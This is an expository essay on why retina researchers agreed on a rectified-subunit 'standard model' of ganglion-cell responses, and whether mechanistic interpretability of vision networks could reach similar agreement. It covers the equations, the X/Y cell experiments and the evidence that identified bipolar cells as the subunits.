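# Why neuroscience agreed on a standard model of the retina, and whether vision networks could get one

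## The retina, vision networks and what counts as a standard model

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue that lines the back of the eye. It turns light into electrical signals, processes them and sends the result to the brain. Neuroscientists have studied its cells for more than a century, and many now explain its responses with one fairly simple circuit model. Markus Meister wrote this model down in *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025), borrowing the term "standard model" from particle physics. He thinks no other area of brain circuit research has a comparable model.

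Artificial vision networks are computer programs that learn from examples to recognise what an image contains. They have a large advantage as objects of study because anyone who has the program can read every connection and record every unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have used this access to explain how parts of these networks work. However, no model of these networks is as widely accepted among specialists as the retinal model is among retina researchers. Whether one could arise depends on what made agreement possible for the retina and how far the same conditions hold for a network.

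### The retina in outline

Retinal neurons fall into five classes. Photoreceptors absorb light, with rods working in dim conditions and cones in daylight. Bipolar cells carry signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells, which send them out of the eye along the optic nerve. The other two classes carry signals sideways across the retina. Horizontal cells link neighbouring photoreceptors and bipolar cells. Amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory, act on bipolar cells, ganglion cells and one another.

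Kolb and Nelson (2003), in *How the Retina Works*, compare the retina to a three-layer cake. The cell bodies of photoreceptors form one layer, those of horizontal, bipolar and amacrine cells form the middle layer, and those of ganglion cells form the third. The frosting between the layers consists of synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. Photoreceptors connect with bipolar and horizontal cells in the outer synaptic layer, and bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells connect in the inner one. In the mouse, the inner synaptic layer is about 40 micrometres thick, and the branches of some ganglion cells stay within a sublayer only one micrometre deep. Photoreceptors lie at the back of the retina, against a layer of pigment cells that supplies them with a light-sensitive molecule, so light has to cross all the other layers to reach them.

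In the dark, a photoreceptor steadily releases a transmitter chemical called glutamate. Light sets off a chain of reactions that closes channels in the cell's membrane, which lowers the voltage inside the cell and reduces glutamate release. Glutamate excites OFF bipolar cells, so they respond when their part of the image darkens, and inhibits ON bipolar cells, so they respond when their part brightens. ON bipolar cells mostly excite ON ganglion cells, and OFF bipolar cells mostly excite OFF ganglion cells, at separate depths in the inner synaptic layer. Nearly all the signals before the ganglion cells are smooth changes in voltage. Ganglion cells turn them into spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses that can travel the length of a nerve. In primates, more than a million ganglion-cell fibres carry these spikes to the brain.

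Horizontal cells pool responses to light over a wide area and send back an opposing signal. A bipolar cell excited by light at one spot therefore responds less when the surrounding area is also bright. Ganglion cells inherit this opposition between centre and surround, and amacrine cells probably sharpen it. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it, together with the pattern there that drives it. Many ganglion cells have receptive fields shaped like concentric disks. Others respond to more specific features, such as motion in one direction.

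The retina is small only in some respects, so its size may not be why neuroscientists were able to explain it. The tissue is less than half a millimetre thick, but Masland (2012) puts the number of rods alone at about 100 million. Meister counts between 100 and 140 types of neuron, about 40 of them ganglion cells, and each of those 40 is the output of its own version of the circuit. A later section explains why specialists regard the types as real divisions and not just a convenient way to sort cells. The counts have changed a good deal since *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) gave 60 to 80 types in all, including 15 to 20 types of ganglion cell, though Kolb and Nelson still give about 20 ganglion cell types. The number also varies by species, and according to Huang, Tawfik and Samuel, humans have roughly half as many ganglion cell types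 as mice.

The retina has few successive stages. On the direct path from a cone, a signal crosses one synapse to a bipolar cell and a second to a ganglion cell, then leaves the eye. The path from the rods is longer in mammals, because rod bipolar cells reach ganglion cells only through amacrine cells, and the retina has feedback loops throughout. Even so, the chain is short compared with the twenty or more layers of many artificial networks.

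### Two kinds of vision network

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A unit in the first layer covers a small window of this grid, perhaps five pixels by five. It multiplies every number in the window by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The same set of weights, or filter, applies at every position, so one filter yields a map of the places where its pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the maps they produce. Units in later layers respond to larger regions of the image because each combines the outputs of units that already cover a window. A last stage converts the final maps into a score for each category, such as a breed of dog. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting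 them to reduce errors on a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers speak of a "neuron" in such a network, they usually mean one filter at all its positions, which makes it closer to a population of identical retinal cells than to a single cell.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side. It converts each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, often a dozen or more, each of which updates them in two steps. In the first step, called attention, the network uses each patch's vector to compute three others, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches and converts the matches into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the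 result to the patch's vector. The network computes several such mixtures in parallel, each with different learned weights. In the second step, a small network of ordinary units processes each patch's vector separately. Unlike convolution, attention lets a patch take in information from the far corner of the image in the first block. The strength of the connection between two places also changes from one image to the next, whereas a convolutional filter connects neighbouring positions with the same weights for every image.

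Much of the vocabulary for describing the insides of these networks comes from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours studying individual units, mostly in a convolutional network called InceptionV1. They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations, which can be one unit or a weighted combination of several. A feature typically tracks some recognisable property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, which together perform a computation.

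Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such units to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. For example, they found a car unit in one layer but none in the next, where the car signal was spread over a number of units that mainly responded to dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network saves neurons. Superposition is possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

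### What makes a model standard

Carandini and colleagues, the speakers and organisers of a Society for Neuroscience symposium, proposed a strict test: we know what the visual system does when we can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including those that occur in nature. They added that a standard model determines which findings should surprise the people who share it.

According to Carandini and colleagues, visual neuroscience had a standard model until the 1990s, the linear receptive field. It predicts a response as a weighted sum of the image. The model was easy to understand and calculate with, and a phenomenon it could not predict was worth publishing because of that failure. Researchers looked for such phenomena and found them, both in the retina and at later stages. Some revised models came close to replacing the linear model for particular effects, but Carandini and colleagues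 judged that by 2005 the field no longer had a simple standard model for each stage of vision.

So a model can organise a whole field's work and still predict poorly. Conversely, someone could fit a very large artificial network to recordings from ganglion cells and predict their spikes closely. That network would be of little use as a baseline, because nobody could say, before running it, which new results would be surprising. Meister values the retinal model because its few ingredients cover a wide range of phenomena and a person can reason about its behaviour without an explicit calculation.

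The two accounts differ on what a model's parts should be. Carandini and colleagues wanted compact functional models that state what a neuron computes, and they thought it might even be preferable if the parts did not map directly onto known anatomy. In Meister's model the central parts are bipolar cells, which are visible under a microscope. This difference matters for artificial networks because finding a formula for a unit's output is a separate achievement from describing the connections that produce it.

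*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Computes?* (2007), a conference poster, called the 2005 discussion rather specialised because it dealt mostly with how well one can predict responses from noise stimuli. That is a little unfair to the contributors who worked on later stages of vision, some of whom had tested their models on film, including a Disney cartoon and footage from a camera on a cat's head. The criticism was fairer for the retina, where most modellers had worked with white noise, a random flicker. Carandini and colleagues were themselves surprised that so few had tried natural scenes.

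Twenty years later Meister described what looks like a standard model in everyday use. Three reviewers of a manuscript on visual processing in the retina independently wrote that the phenomenon was new and exciting and that the paper deserved publication. Each added that the model "we have for how the retina works" could explain everything in the manuscript, and gave the explanation, including some of the quantitative details. Meister concluded that a standard model exists "at least in the minds of many scientists", and wrote the article to describe it.

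The episode is decent evidence of agreement, because the reviewers separately applied the same view to something none of them had seen before. But it is a single anecdote about three people, and the wider consensus is Meister's report of what many scientists think. Meister has some thirty years in the field but cites no vote or survey. The reviewers also had the results in front of them, and explaining a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one. The story is therefore better evidence of what specialists agree on than of how their model would do on the 2005 test.

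Meister had already made the claim in the abstract of a May 2022 seminar, calling the model a baseline for evaluating new claims and major revisions increasingly unlikely. Kolb and Nelson are more reserved in the 2025 update of their review. They place the field half-way to understanding the interplay among all the retina's nerve cells and suspect that much remains to be learned. The assessments differ partly because their scope differs. Meister's model has to account for the spikes of ganglion cells in response to light, while Kolb and Nelson consider every cell and its chemistry, including the signal from horizontal cells back to cones, whose mechanism specialists have debated for decades.

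### Interpretability as a pre-paradigmatic field

In 2020, Olah and colleagues compared their own field, interpretability, to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, which has no such agreement. For Kuhn, a paradigm is the theories, methods and standards that a scientific community takes for granted while it works on particular puzzles. Until a field has one, its members argue over fundamentals and struggle to build on each other's results.

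Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers had not agreed on what the objects of study are, which methods to use on them, or how to evaluate the results. Some researchers with a background in deep learning wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, while others from human-computer interaction wanted trials with users. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. They also reported that researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features at all. It seems unlikely that three reviewers from that community would independently offer the same explanation of a new finding.

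*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, because it took nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of cognition through simple neural networks. These include the idea that a representation can spread over many neurons, and the practice of finding out what a neuron does by searching for the stimuli that excite it most. Sharkey thinks the field is in a later stage of Kuhn's scheme, a crisis, when results that the paradigm cannot accommodate pile up and people begin to question its assumptions. One of the unsolved problems Sharkey lists is the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey grants that someone who regards the field as a branch of machine learning could still fairly call it pre-paradigmatic.

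Researchers lack a common baseline whether their field is in crisis over the definition of its basic unit or has no paradigm at all, so this dispute has limited bearing on the comparison with the retina. The field's standards of evaluation were also still unsettled in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving and proposes its own evaluation framework.

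A paradigm is weaker than a standard model. It supplies concepts and methods, but a field can have both without a quantitative account that its members would use when a new result arrives. If Sharkey is right about where interpretability got its ideas, it shares them with people who study every part of the brain, and Meister knows of only one part where those ideas have led to a standard model.

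## How the retinal model works

The retinal model is a formula for the response of one ganglion cell to a pattern of light on the photoreceptors. First, each of many bipolar cells takes a weighted sum of the light in its own small patch of the image. Each sum then passes through a fixed curve, called a rectifier, which usually removes or shrinks its negative part. Finally, the ganglion cell adds up the results. Most of what the model can explain depends on the rectifier. A bipolar cell together with its rectifier is called a rectified subunit of the ganglion cell's receptive field.

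### The equations

Meister writes the first stage as

Bᵢ(x, t) = ∫∫ Kᵢ(x′ − x, t′ − t) S(x′, t′) dx′ dt′

The stimulus S(x′, t′) is the light at point x′ on the retina at time t′, measured relative to the background level, so a brightening is positive and a darkening is negative. Bᵢ(x, t) is the signal at time t in a bipolar cell of type i at position x. Kᵢ is the kernel for that type, with one weight for each combination of spatial offset and delay. The integral multiplies the light at each point and moment by its weight and adds up the products. For an ON bipolar cell, the weights are positive for light that has recently fallen close to the cell and weakly negative for light a little further away. For an OFF cell, the signs are reversed.

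The second stage is the sum in the ganglion cell:

Gⱼ(x, t) = Σᵢ Σₓ′ wⱼᵢ(x′ − x) Nⱼᵢ(Bᵢ(x′, t))

Gⱼ(x, t) is the response of a ganglion cell of type j at position x, and the sums run over all bipolar types i and all their positions x′. The weight wⱼᵢ sets how strongly a bipolar cell at a given offset contributes. The curve Nⱼᵢ describes transmission across the synapse from the bipolar cell to the ganglion cell. It is typically either a rectifier, with no output for negative input and proportional output for positive input, or an S-shaped curve. The curve is nonlinear because a synapse that releases little transmitter at rest can release much more but hardly any less. G can represent a firing rate, or a current that drives a separate model of how the cell generates spikes.

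Horizontal and amacrine cells do not appear in these two lines. Many modellers fold their effects into the kernel: the ring of opposite sign around a bipolar cell's patch comes from lateral signals, and feedback from amacrine cells helps to keep its response brief. For this reason Zapp, Nitsche and Gollisch (2022), in *Retinal receptive-field substructure*, describe subunits as "effective bipolar cells". When inhibition needs a place of its own, Meister models an amacrine cell in the same way as a ganglion cell,

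Aₖ(x, t) = Σᵢ Σₓ′ uₖᵢ(x′ − x) Lₖᵢ(Bᵢ(x′, t))

and adds its output to the ganglion cell's sum:

Gⱼ(x, t) = Σᵢ Σₓ′ wⱼᵢ(x′ − x) Nⱼᵢ(Bᵢ(x′, t)) + Σₖ Σₓ″ vⱼₖ(x″ − x) Mⱼₖ(Aₖ(x″, t))

Aₖ is the signal of an amacrine cell of type k. The weights u and curves L describe the synapses from bipolar to amacrine cells, and v and M describe those from amacrine to ganglion cells. The weights v are negative because these amacrine cells are inhibitory. Few studies use the full equation. Many also assume one curve for all bipolar types, which can mislead because ON bipolar cells tend to transmit more linearly than OFF ones.

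If all the curves were straight lines, the two stages would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The ganglion cell would act as a single large filter, and dividing it into subunits would not change its response.

### X cells and Y cells

Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson first distinguished two kinds of ganglion cell in the cat, X and Y, in 1966. The usual test uses a grating whose light and dark bars repeatedly swap places. Hochstein and Shapley (1976) confirmed in *Quantitative analysis of retinal ganglion cell classifications* that every X cell has a grating position at which it does not respond to the swap. A Y cell responds at every position, firing each time the bars swap. They swap twice per cycle, so its response has double the frequency of the stimulus.

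To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a ganglion cell has two subunits, each with weight 1, that respond to changes in light. When the grating reverses, one subunit's patch brightens and gives it an input of +2, while the other's darkens and gives it −2. If N is linear, the ganglion cell receives 2 − 2 = 0 and does not fire, like an X cell. If N is rectifying, the negative input becomes 0 and the cell receives 2 + 0 = 2. At the next reversal the subunits' inputs swap and the total is again 2, so the cell fires at every reversal, like a Y cell.

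If N passes negative inputs at a fraction *a* of their size, the response to a reversal becomes 2 − 2*a*, so changing *a* moves the cell between the two types. A uniform brightening gives both subunits +2, so the cell's response to it doesn't depend on *a*.

| Fraction *a* | Grating reversal | Uniform brightening | Uniform darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear, X cell) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
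| 0 (fully rectified, Y cell) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A negative total in the table stands for firing below the resting rate.

The idea of small rectifying subunits came from Hochstein and Shapley's (1976) recordings of 24 Y cells, described in *Linear and Nonlinear Spatial Subunits in Y Cat Retinal Ganglion Cells*. They pointed out that no sum of linear responses can double a frequency. As they made the grating's bars finer, the response at the grating's own frequency died away while the doubled response survived. Whatever produced the doubling therefore had to be smaller than the centre of the receptive field, and they estimated that it was about a third of the centre's size. They also placed two bars in the outer part of a receptive field. Each bar alone produced a burst of spikes mainly when it went dark. When the bars alternated, one darkening as the other brightened, the bursts added up to two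 per cycle because the brightening bar produced no inhibition to cancel the other's burst.

Hochstein and Shapley's model had a linear centre and a linear surround alongside the rectifying subunits. *The Receptive-Field Spatial Structure of Cat Retinal Y Cells* (Enroth-Cugell and Freeman, 1987) describes a model with only a single set of pathways. Each subunit has its own centre and surround and feeds a rectifier of the form *g* = *f* + *qf*², where *f* is the input and *g* the output. For inputs of +2 and −2, the two outputs add up to 8*q*, which is zero when *q* is zero, so *q* has the same role as 1 − *a* in the example.

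The two curves do differ for low-contrast stimuli. The response to a reversal grows in proportion to contrast with the fraction *a*, but as the square of contrast with the squared term. A Y cell with the squared term therefore behaves almost linearly when contrast is low. Hochstein and Shapley found proportional growth, while Enroth-Cugell and Freeman found growth with a power of about 1.4 or 1.5, between the two. Both pairs agreed that Y cells rectify, but they disagreed on the exact shape of the curve.

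Something close to *a* can be measured in a living retina. In *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021) flashed checkerboards at mouse retinas and varied the contrast of the two sets of tiles independently. Their index divides the response to opposite contrasts in the two sets by the response when only one set changes. In the example, this ratio is 2(1 − *a*)/2, or 1 − *a*. Mouse cells range from almost linear to strongly rectifying. Hochstein and Shapley had reported two groups without overlap in the cat, so the values of *a* may not form a continuum in every species, even though the model allows any value.

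The parameter may not be fixed even for one cell. In *Receptive field center-surround interactions mediate context-dependent spatial contrast encoding in the retina*, Turner, Schwartz and Rieke (2018) studied parasol cells, a common ganglion cell type in monkeys, and found that light in the surround changes how the centre adds up its inputs. They propose that some surround signals raise the voltage of the bipolar cells, which moves their synapses onto a straighter part of the curve. The same cell can then sum light more like a Y cell or more like an X cell, depending on the setting.

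### Where the simplifications fail

The kernels and weights in the equations depend only on the offset x′ − x, so all ganglion cells of one type follow the same rule at every position, much like a convolutional filter. Real retinas follow this only approximately. In primates, the size and density of receptive fields change a great deal between the fovea, the small area of sharpest vision, and the edge of the retina. Most experiments cover a patch so small that these changes hardly matter, and a modeller who needs to cover a larger area can let the kernels vary with position.

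The linear kernel is a more doubtful assumption. Photoreceptors greatly adjust their sensitivity to the light they have recently received, which no linear filter can do. Meister argues that this effect is weak in many experiments because they vary the light over a limited range. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues tested this in monkeys in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (2026). Under random flicker around one average light level, cones responded almost linearly, but the horizontal and bipolar cells they feed did not, so the cone's output synapse must already distort the signal. At high contrast, the cones themselves responded more to darkening than to an equal brightening.

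These effects can even reverse the sign of a response. Raval and colleagues showed a horizontal cell a patch of a photograph in which a bright branch crossed a slightly dark background. The patch was brighter on average than the screen before it, yet the cell responded as if the light had dimmed, because the cones had amplified the many dark pixels more than the few bright ones. Schreyer and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear spatial integration in retinal bipolar cells*, had already found that salamander bipolar cells often sum light nonlinearly within their own small receptive fields. One can repair the model by putting a cone model before the kernel. With this change and an asymmetric synapse, Raval and colleagues explained over 90 per cent of the variance in the responses of each of 13 horizontal cells to flicker whose average level and contrast repeatedly changed abruptly.

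A further simplification puts all the timing into K, while the curves and weights act instantly. This is reasonable because the photoreceptor is by far the slowest neuron in the retina, but it fails when small delays matter. Inhibition from an amacrine cell crosses one more synapse than direct excitation, so it arrives slightly late, and a ganglion cell can respond briefly to a change before the inhibition cuts it off. Synapses also weaken with use, which fixed curves leave out. Zapp and colleagues point out that it also matters where a cell adapts. A second object that enters the receptive field by a different path still gets a full response if each subunit adapts separately, but a reduced one if the whole cell adapts.

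Finally, the equations represent every neuron as a point with a single signal. The starburst amacrine cell, which is central to detecting the direction of motion, seems to carry out a different computation in each segment of its branches. Amacrine cells can also inhibit one output terminal of a bipolar cell without affecting the others. Meister proposes counting each branch or terminal as a separate subunit. This keeps the form of the equation, but the number of subunits no longer equals the number of cells.

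### One equation, many responses

Meister argues that these equations, with different parameters, produce many responses that once seemed puzzling. The bipolar kernels already contain the opposition between centre and surround, and amacrine cells that collect signals over a wide area add inhibition from further out. Sensitivity to fine texture arises by the same mechanism as in the Y cell. If the curves rectify, a pattern much finer than the ganglion cell's receptive field can still excite the cell, because the small subunits pick up light and dark patches that would cancel in a single large filter.

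The timing of spikes can depend on which types of bipolar cell a ganglion cell gets input from. Some ganglion cells fire a short burst after both a brightening and a dimming, but sooner after a dimming. In the model, such a cell sums the inputs from ON and OFF bipolar cells, and the ON kernel is slightly slower. The delay probably arises in the chain of reactions by which ON bipolar cells detect glutamate. The brain could use the time of the first spike to tell a brightening from a dimming.

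Direction selectivity requires inhibition that is offset to one side. Suppose starburst amacrine cells collect light mainly from the left of the region that excites a ganglion cell, and their inhibition arrives with a delay. An object coming from the left triggers the inhibition first, so the delayed inhibition reaches the ganglion cell at the same time as the excitation and cancels it. An object coming from the right excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. In the equations, the excitatory weights w and the amacrine weights u have different centres. Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed an asymmetric circuit of this kind for the rabbit in 1965. This asymmetry explains much of direction selectivity but not all of it, because the starburst cell's own branches already favour one direction.

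Other ganglion cells fire when a textured object moves differently from its background and stay silent when the whole scene moves together, as it does whenever the eye moves. The circuit change here is an amacrine input with rectifying subunits spread over the background. Because the subunits rectify, any movement of the background texture excites the amacrine cells, whatever its average brightness. Their inhibition suppresses the ganglion cell's excitation when the two coincide, as they do when object and background move together, so the cell fires when the object moves on its own. Zapp and colleagues list cells of this kind in salamanders, rabbits and mice.

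A preference for approaching objects can arise in more than one way. Appleby and Manookin (2020), in *Selectivity to approaching motion in retinal inputs to the dorsal visual pathway*, recorded from monkey ganglion cells while a texture grew coarser, as it does when a surface comes closer, and then played the same images in reverse. Parasol cells and several other types fired more to the approaching version. The researchers then ran 500 textures at five speeds through two models that differed only in N. The model with linear subunits responded equally to both directions, while the model with rectifying subunits in both the centre and the surround responded more strongly to approach at every speed.

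In the mouse, an OFF ganglion cell seems to use inhibition from the ON pathway to distinguish approach from sideways movement. When a dark object slides sideways, it uncovers a brighter background behind it, and this brightening triggers inhibition that suppresses the cell's response. A dark object that only grows, as it does when approaching, uncovers no background and so doesn't trigger this inhibition.

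Motion anticipation is the item on Meister's list that fits the equations least well. In *General features of the retinal connectome determine the computation of motion anticipation*, Johnston and Lagnado (2015) found that goldfish ganglion cells respond ahead of a moving object, even though photoreceptors are slow. After a flash, their 25 ganglion cells took 62 milliseconds on average to reach peak firing. When a bar moved across the receptive field, firing peaked 46 milliseconds before its front edge reached the centre. In seven of the nine cells they tested, however, the excitation from bipolar cells peaked 158 milliseconds after the bar reached the centre.

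Inhibition from amacrine cells made the ganglion cells' response peak earlier. Johnston and Lagnado disabled this inhibition in single ganglion cells by filling them with a chloride solution, which left the rest of the retina intact. In six cells, the peak moved from 18 milliseconds before the bar's front edge reached the centre to about 210 milliseconds after. They reproduced the shift in a computer model that placed excitatory and inhibitory synapses at random over the ganglion cell's branches, with about two inhibitory synapses for each excitatory one.

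Meister counts this as a success for the standard model. But Johnston and Lagnado's model uses a detailed tree of branches instead of a point neuron, and the interaction happens locally within that tree. Inhibition in their model also works by shunting, opening channels through which the excitatory current leaks away. This is closer to dividing the excitation than to subtracting from it, whereas Meister's model adds the amacrine term to the sum.

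One rival explanation is gain control, in which a cell's sensitivity drops soon after an object enters its receptive field, so its firing peaks early. In Souihel and Cessac's *On the potential role of lateral connectivity in retinal anticipation* (2021), simulated connections between neighbouring cells strengthened the effect of gain control. *Distinct inhibitory connectivity motifs could trigger distinct forms of anticipation* (2026) still calls it an open question how retinal circuits produce such predictions.

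### Whether a good fit proves anything

A sum of many filtered and rectified signals is a universal approximator. Proofs published in 1989 show that, with enough units and a free choice of filters and weights, such a sum can match any continuous function of its inputs as closely as desired. Meister sees this as one of the model's attractions because it may help explain why evolution arrived at this layout. The same property is the basis of the main objection to the model, which is that if its parameters can be set to reproduce any response, reproducing the responses of a particular ganglion cell is poor evidence that the cell works that way.

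According to Zapp and colleagues, two-layer convolutional networks fitted to recordings from salamander ganglion cells can predict the cells' responses better than a single LN model. Some units in these networks resemble bipolar or amacrine cells, but the networks as a whole do not correspond directly to the retina's wiring, so their accuracy does not show which cell does what.

The mathematical result assumes freedoms that a retinal model does not have. There are only about a dozen types of bipolar cell, and each type has to use the same kernel at every position. Bipolar cells excite ganglion cells, so w has to be positive, and amacrine cells inhibit them, so v has to be negative. Exceptions to these rules are so rare that researchers were very surprised to discover a cell with an amacrine shape and excitatory synapses.

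These restrictions make some responses impossible. In the two-subunit example, with excitation only and any *a* between 0 and 1, spreading the same total light unevenly over the two patches can raise the response or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. Karamanlis and Gollisch found that about 5 per cent of their mouse cells fired less to images with more contrast inside the receptive field, at the same average brightness. No *a* in that range can produce such a cell. A modeller has to give it a curve that flattens at high inputs, or some inhibition, and an experimenter can look for either.

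Researchers can use anatomy to set some of the model's parameters before fitting it. In one mouse study that Zapp and colleagues describe, researchers reconstructed the branches of a ganglion cell and used them to set the positions and weights of its subunits. The model's predictions were accurate only when the layout was correct. Researchers can also use anatomy to check the model after fitting. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* (2015) reports that subunits inferred by stimulating individual cones agree with the known arrangement of one class of bipolar cell. Other researchers have matched fitted subunits to bipolar cells they recorded directly, as a later section describes.

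Researchers can measure other parameters separately. Enroth-Cugell and Freeman worked out the radius of a subunit from how fine a grating had to be for the doubled response to fade, and the radius of the whole centre from responses to narrow bars. In their model, the square of the centre's radius is the sum of the squares of the subunit's radius and the radius over which the ganglion cell pools, so the pooling radius can be calculated from the other two. For one cell, the subunit radius was 0.21 degrees of visual angle and the pooling radius 0.77, which gives a centre radius of about 0.80. Enroth-Cugell and Freeman set one time constant arbitrarily and adjusted only two numbers by eye, *q* and the strength of a gain control that Meister's equations lack. The model then reproduced the general shape of responses to both bars and gratings, though they did not claim an exact match.

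I find the best answer to the objection in a case where the model failed.

 

Appleby and Manookin took the sizes of their subunits from published measurements, and most of the other properties from their own recordings. They then designed a stimulus for which this model predicted no preference, a ring that expanded or shrank within the centre of the receptive field. But ON parasol cells fired about 85 spikes per second to an expanding bright ring and about 7 to a shrinking one. Because the parameters had been measured, the model made a definite prediction that these recordings showed to be wrong, whereas a model with freely adjustable parameters might have been fitted to the results afterwards.

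Appleby and Manookin repaired the model by adding electrical connections between neighbouring bipolar cells, placed before the rectifying curve. They scored selectivity as the difference between the responses to the two directions divided by their sum. The ON model scored 0.56 with the connections, but only 0.09 when the subunits were enlarged to imitate the spread of signals through such connections. The researchers took the strength of the connections from an earlier study rather than choosing it to make the model fit. However, Meister includes the connections only in his description of retinal biology, not in his equations. If modellers can add a known biological mechanism whenever the equations fail, the standard model is harder to refute than any one version of it.

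There are also fewer independent measurements of inhibition than of excitation. Zapp and colleagues list how to obtain the parameters of inhibitory interactions from data as an open question. They also note that many explanations of motion detection are proofs of principle, which show that a circuit could produce a response but do not use the actual subunit layout of any one cell. The constraints therefore support the account of Y cells and texture much better than the account of anticipation.

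Even for Y-like cells, a model that fits well may put the rectification in the wrong place. Raval and colleagues found that reversing gratings produced frequency-doubled responses in horizontal and bipolar cells, about half as strong as those in parasol cells. Some of the effect that modellers assign to N, at the bipolar cell's output, must therefore begin in the cones. The two sources have such similar properties that Raval and colleagues could not tell how much each contributes to the ganglion cell's output.

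## Why agreement formed on the retina and not on visual cortex

The idea of a rectifying subunit grew out of an odd result in cats in 1966, and physiologists used it for decades before they could say which cell the subunit was. For a while they mistakenly favored amacrine cells. The experiments that pointed to bipolar cells instead are feasible in the retina but mostly not in the brain areas that process its output.

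### From a puzzle in the cat to an identified cell

Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966), in *The Contrast Sensitivity of Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Cat*, examined how a ganglion cell adds up the light in its receptive field. They recorded from single ganglion cell fibres in the optic tract, on their way to the brain, in anaesthetised cats. A screen switched between an even grey and a grating with the same average brightness. At two positions of the grating, the light gained by one half of the receptive field equalled the light lost by the other half. They classed 25 cells as X cells, which did not respond to the switch at these positions, and 103 as Y cells, which fired both when the grating appeared and when it vanished.

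Enroth-Cugell and Robson concluded from the silence of the X cells that these cells add their inputs linearly, even though their firing rate grows more slowly than contrast does. If the total input stays constant, the signal from a brightened photoreceptor must be the mirror image of the signal from a darkened one. That would happen if the signals were proportional to the light. It would also happen if they departed from proportionality symmetrically about the average brightness, but then the silent positions should have moved when the average changed, and they didn't. The researchers could conclude much less about Y cells. They wrote that linear addition, if it occurred at all, had to be confined to small regions of the receptive field.

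Ten years later, Hochstein and Shapley developed that remark into a mechanism. Besides testing Y cells with fine gratings and paired bars, they covered parts of the screen to locate the source of the frequency-doubled response. They used a grating too fine for the centre of the receptive field to resolve. The cell did not respond when they showed the grating only through a small window over the centre. When they covered the centre and left the rest of the grating visible, the doubled response fell by only about 30 per cent. The source therefore had to consist of many small subunits, because it covered a wide area, mostly outside the centre, yet resolved finer detail than the centre could.

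They also noticed that a subunit was roughly the size they expected for one bipolar cell's receptive field, but they suspected that amacrine cells produced the rectification. In recordings from carp, bipolar cells had followed a flickering light at its own frequency, while some amacrine cells responded at twice that frequency, which suggested that the rectification arose after the bipolar cells. The inference was reasonable, but the recordings didn't rule out bipolar cells, because an electrode inside a bipolar cell may not pick up rectification that happens at the cell's output synapse.

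Evidence for the role of bipolar cells accumulated slowly. Jonathan Demb and colleagues published evidence in 2001 that these cells contribute to the Y cell's behaviour, but Carandini and colleagues still qualified the claim with "apparently" when they cited it in 2005. In 2016, Maxwell Turner and Fred Rieke added evidence that rectification at synapses controls how ganglion cells combine the parts of a natural image. Meister cites both studies and treats the identification as settled, but Raval and colleagues have since found that some of the frequency doubling begins in the cones.

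Jeremy Freeman, Greg Field and colleagues studied the question at the level of single photoreceptors in *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution*. They laid pieces of macaque retina on an array of electrodes and recorded from OFF midget cells, small ganglion cells that serve sharp vision. They used a very fine random pattern to locate the cones that fed each cell, then darkened one cone while brightening another by the same amount. If the ganglion cell simply added up the signals from its cones, the two signals should have cancelled. In 73 of 78 pairs, the response was at least half as large as the response to darkening one cone alone. In the other five pairs the signals cancelled, as expected if both cones fed the same bipolar cell and their signals were combined before the rectifier.

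The researchers could not test every pair of cones in this way, so they fitted a subunit model to hundreds of cells and used the fit to group the cones. In about half of the cells, every subunit contained a single cone. This evidence is weaker than the cone-pair experiment, because a simpler model that gave each cone its own subunit predicted the responses almost as well, with a difference of at most about 10 per cent. The groupings are credible mainly because they match the connections anatomists have found between cones and bipolar cells.

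Electron microscopy added anatomical evidence. Anatomists can trace each neuron's branches through stacks of very thin slices and see which neurons touch. Meister cites a 2013 reconstruction of the mouse retina's inner synaptic layer in support of the asymmetric circuit that Barlow and Levick had inferred from the spikes of direction-selective cells. By the 2010s, a sceptic would have had to explain away evidence from spike recordings, single-cone stimulation and anatomy, gathered by different laboratories with different instruments and in several species.

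### What the retina offers an experimenter

Meister attributes this success to what he calls fortuitous conditions. The retina is self-contained, with clearly defined inputs and outputs. It keeps most of its function in a dish, and experimenters can control its whole input layer with light. His list omits two other advantages that recur in the experiments above. Electrode arrays can record many of the retina's outputs at once, and there are few stages between input and output.

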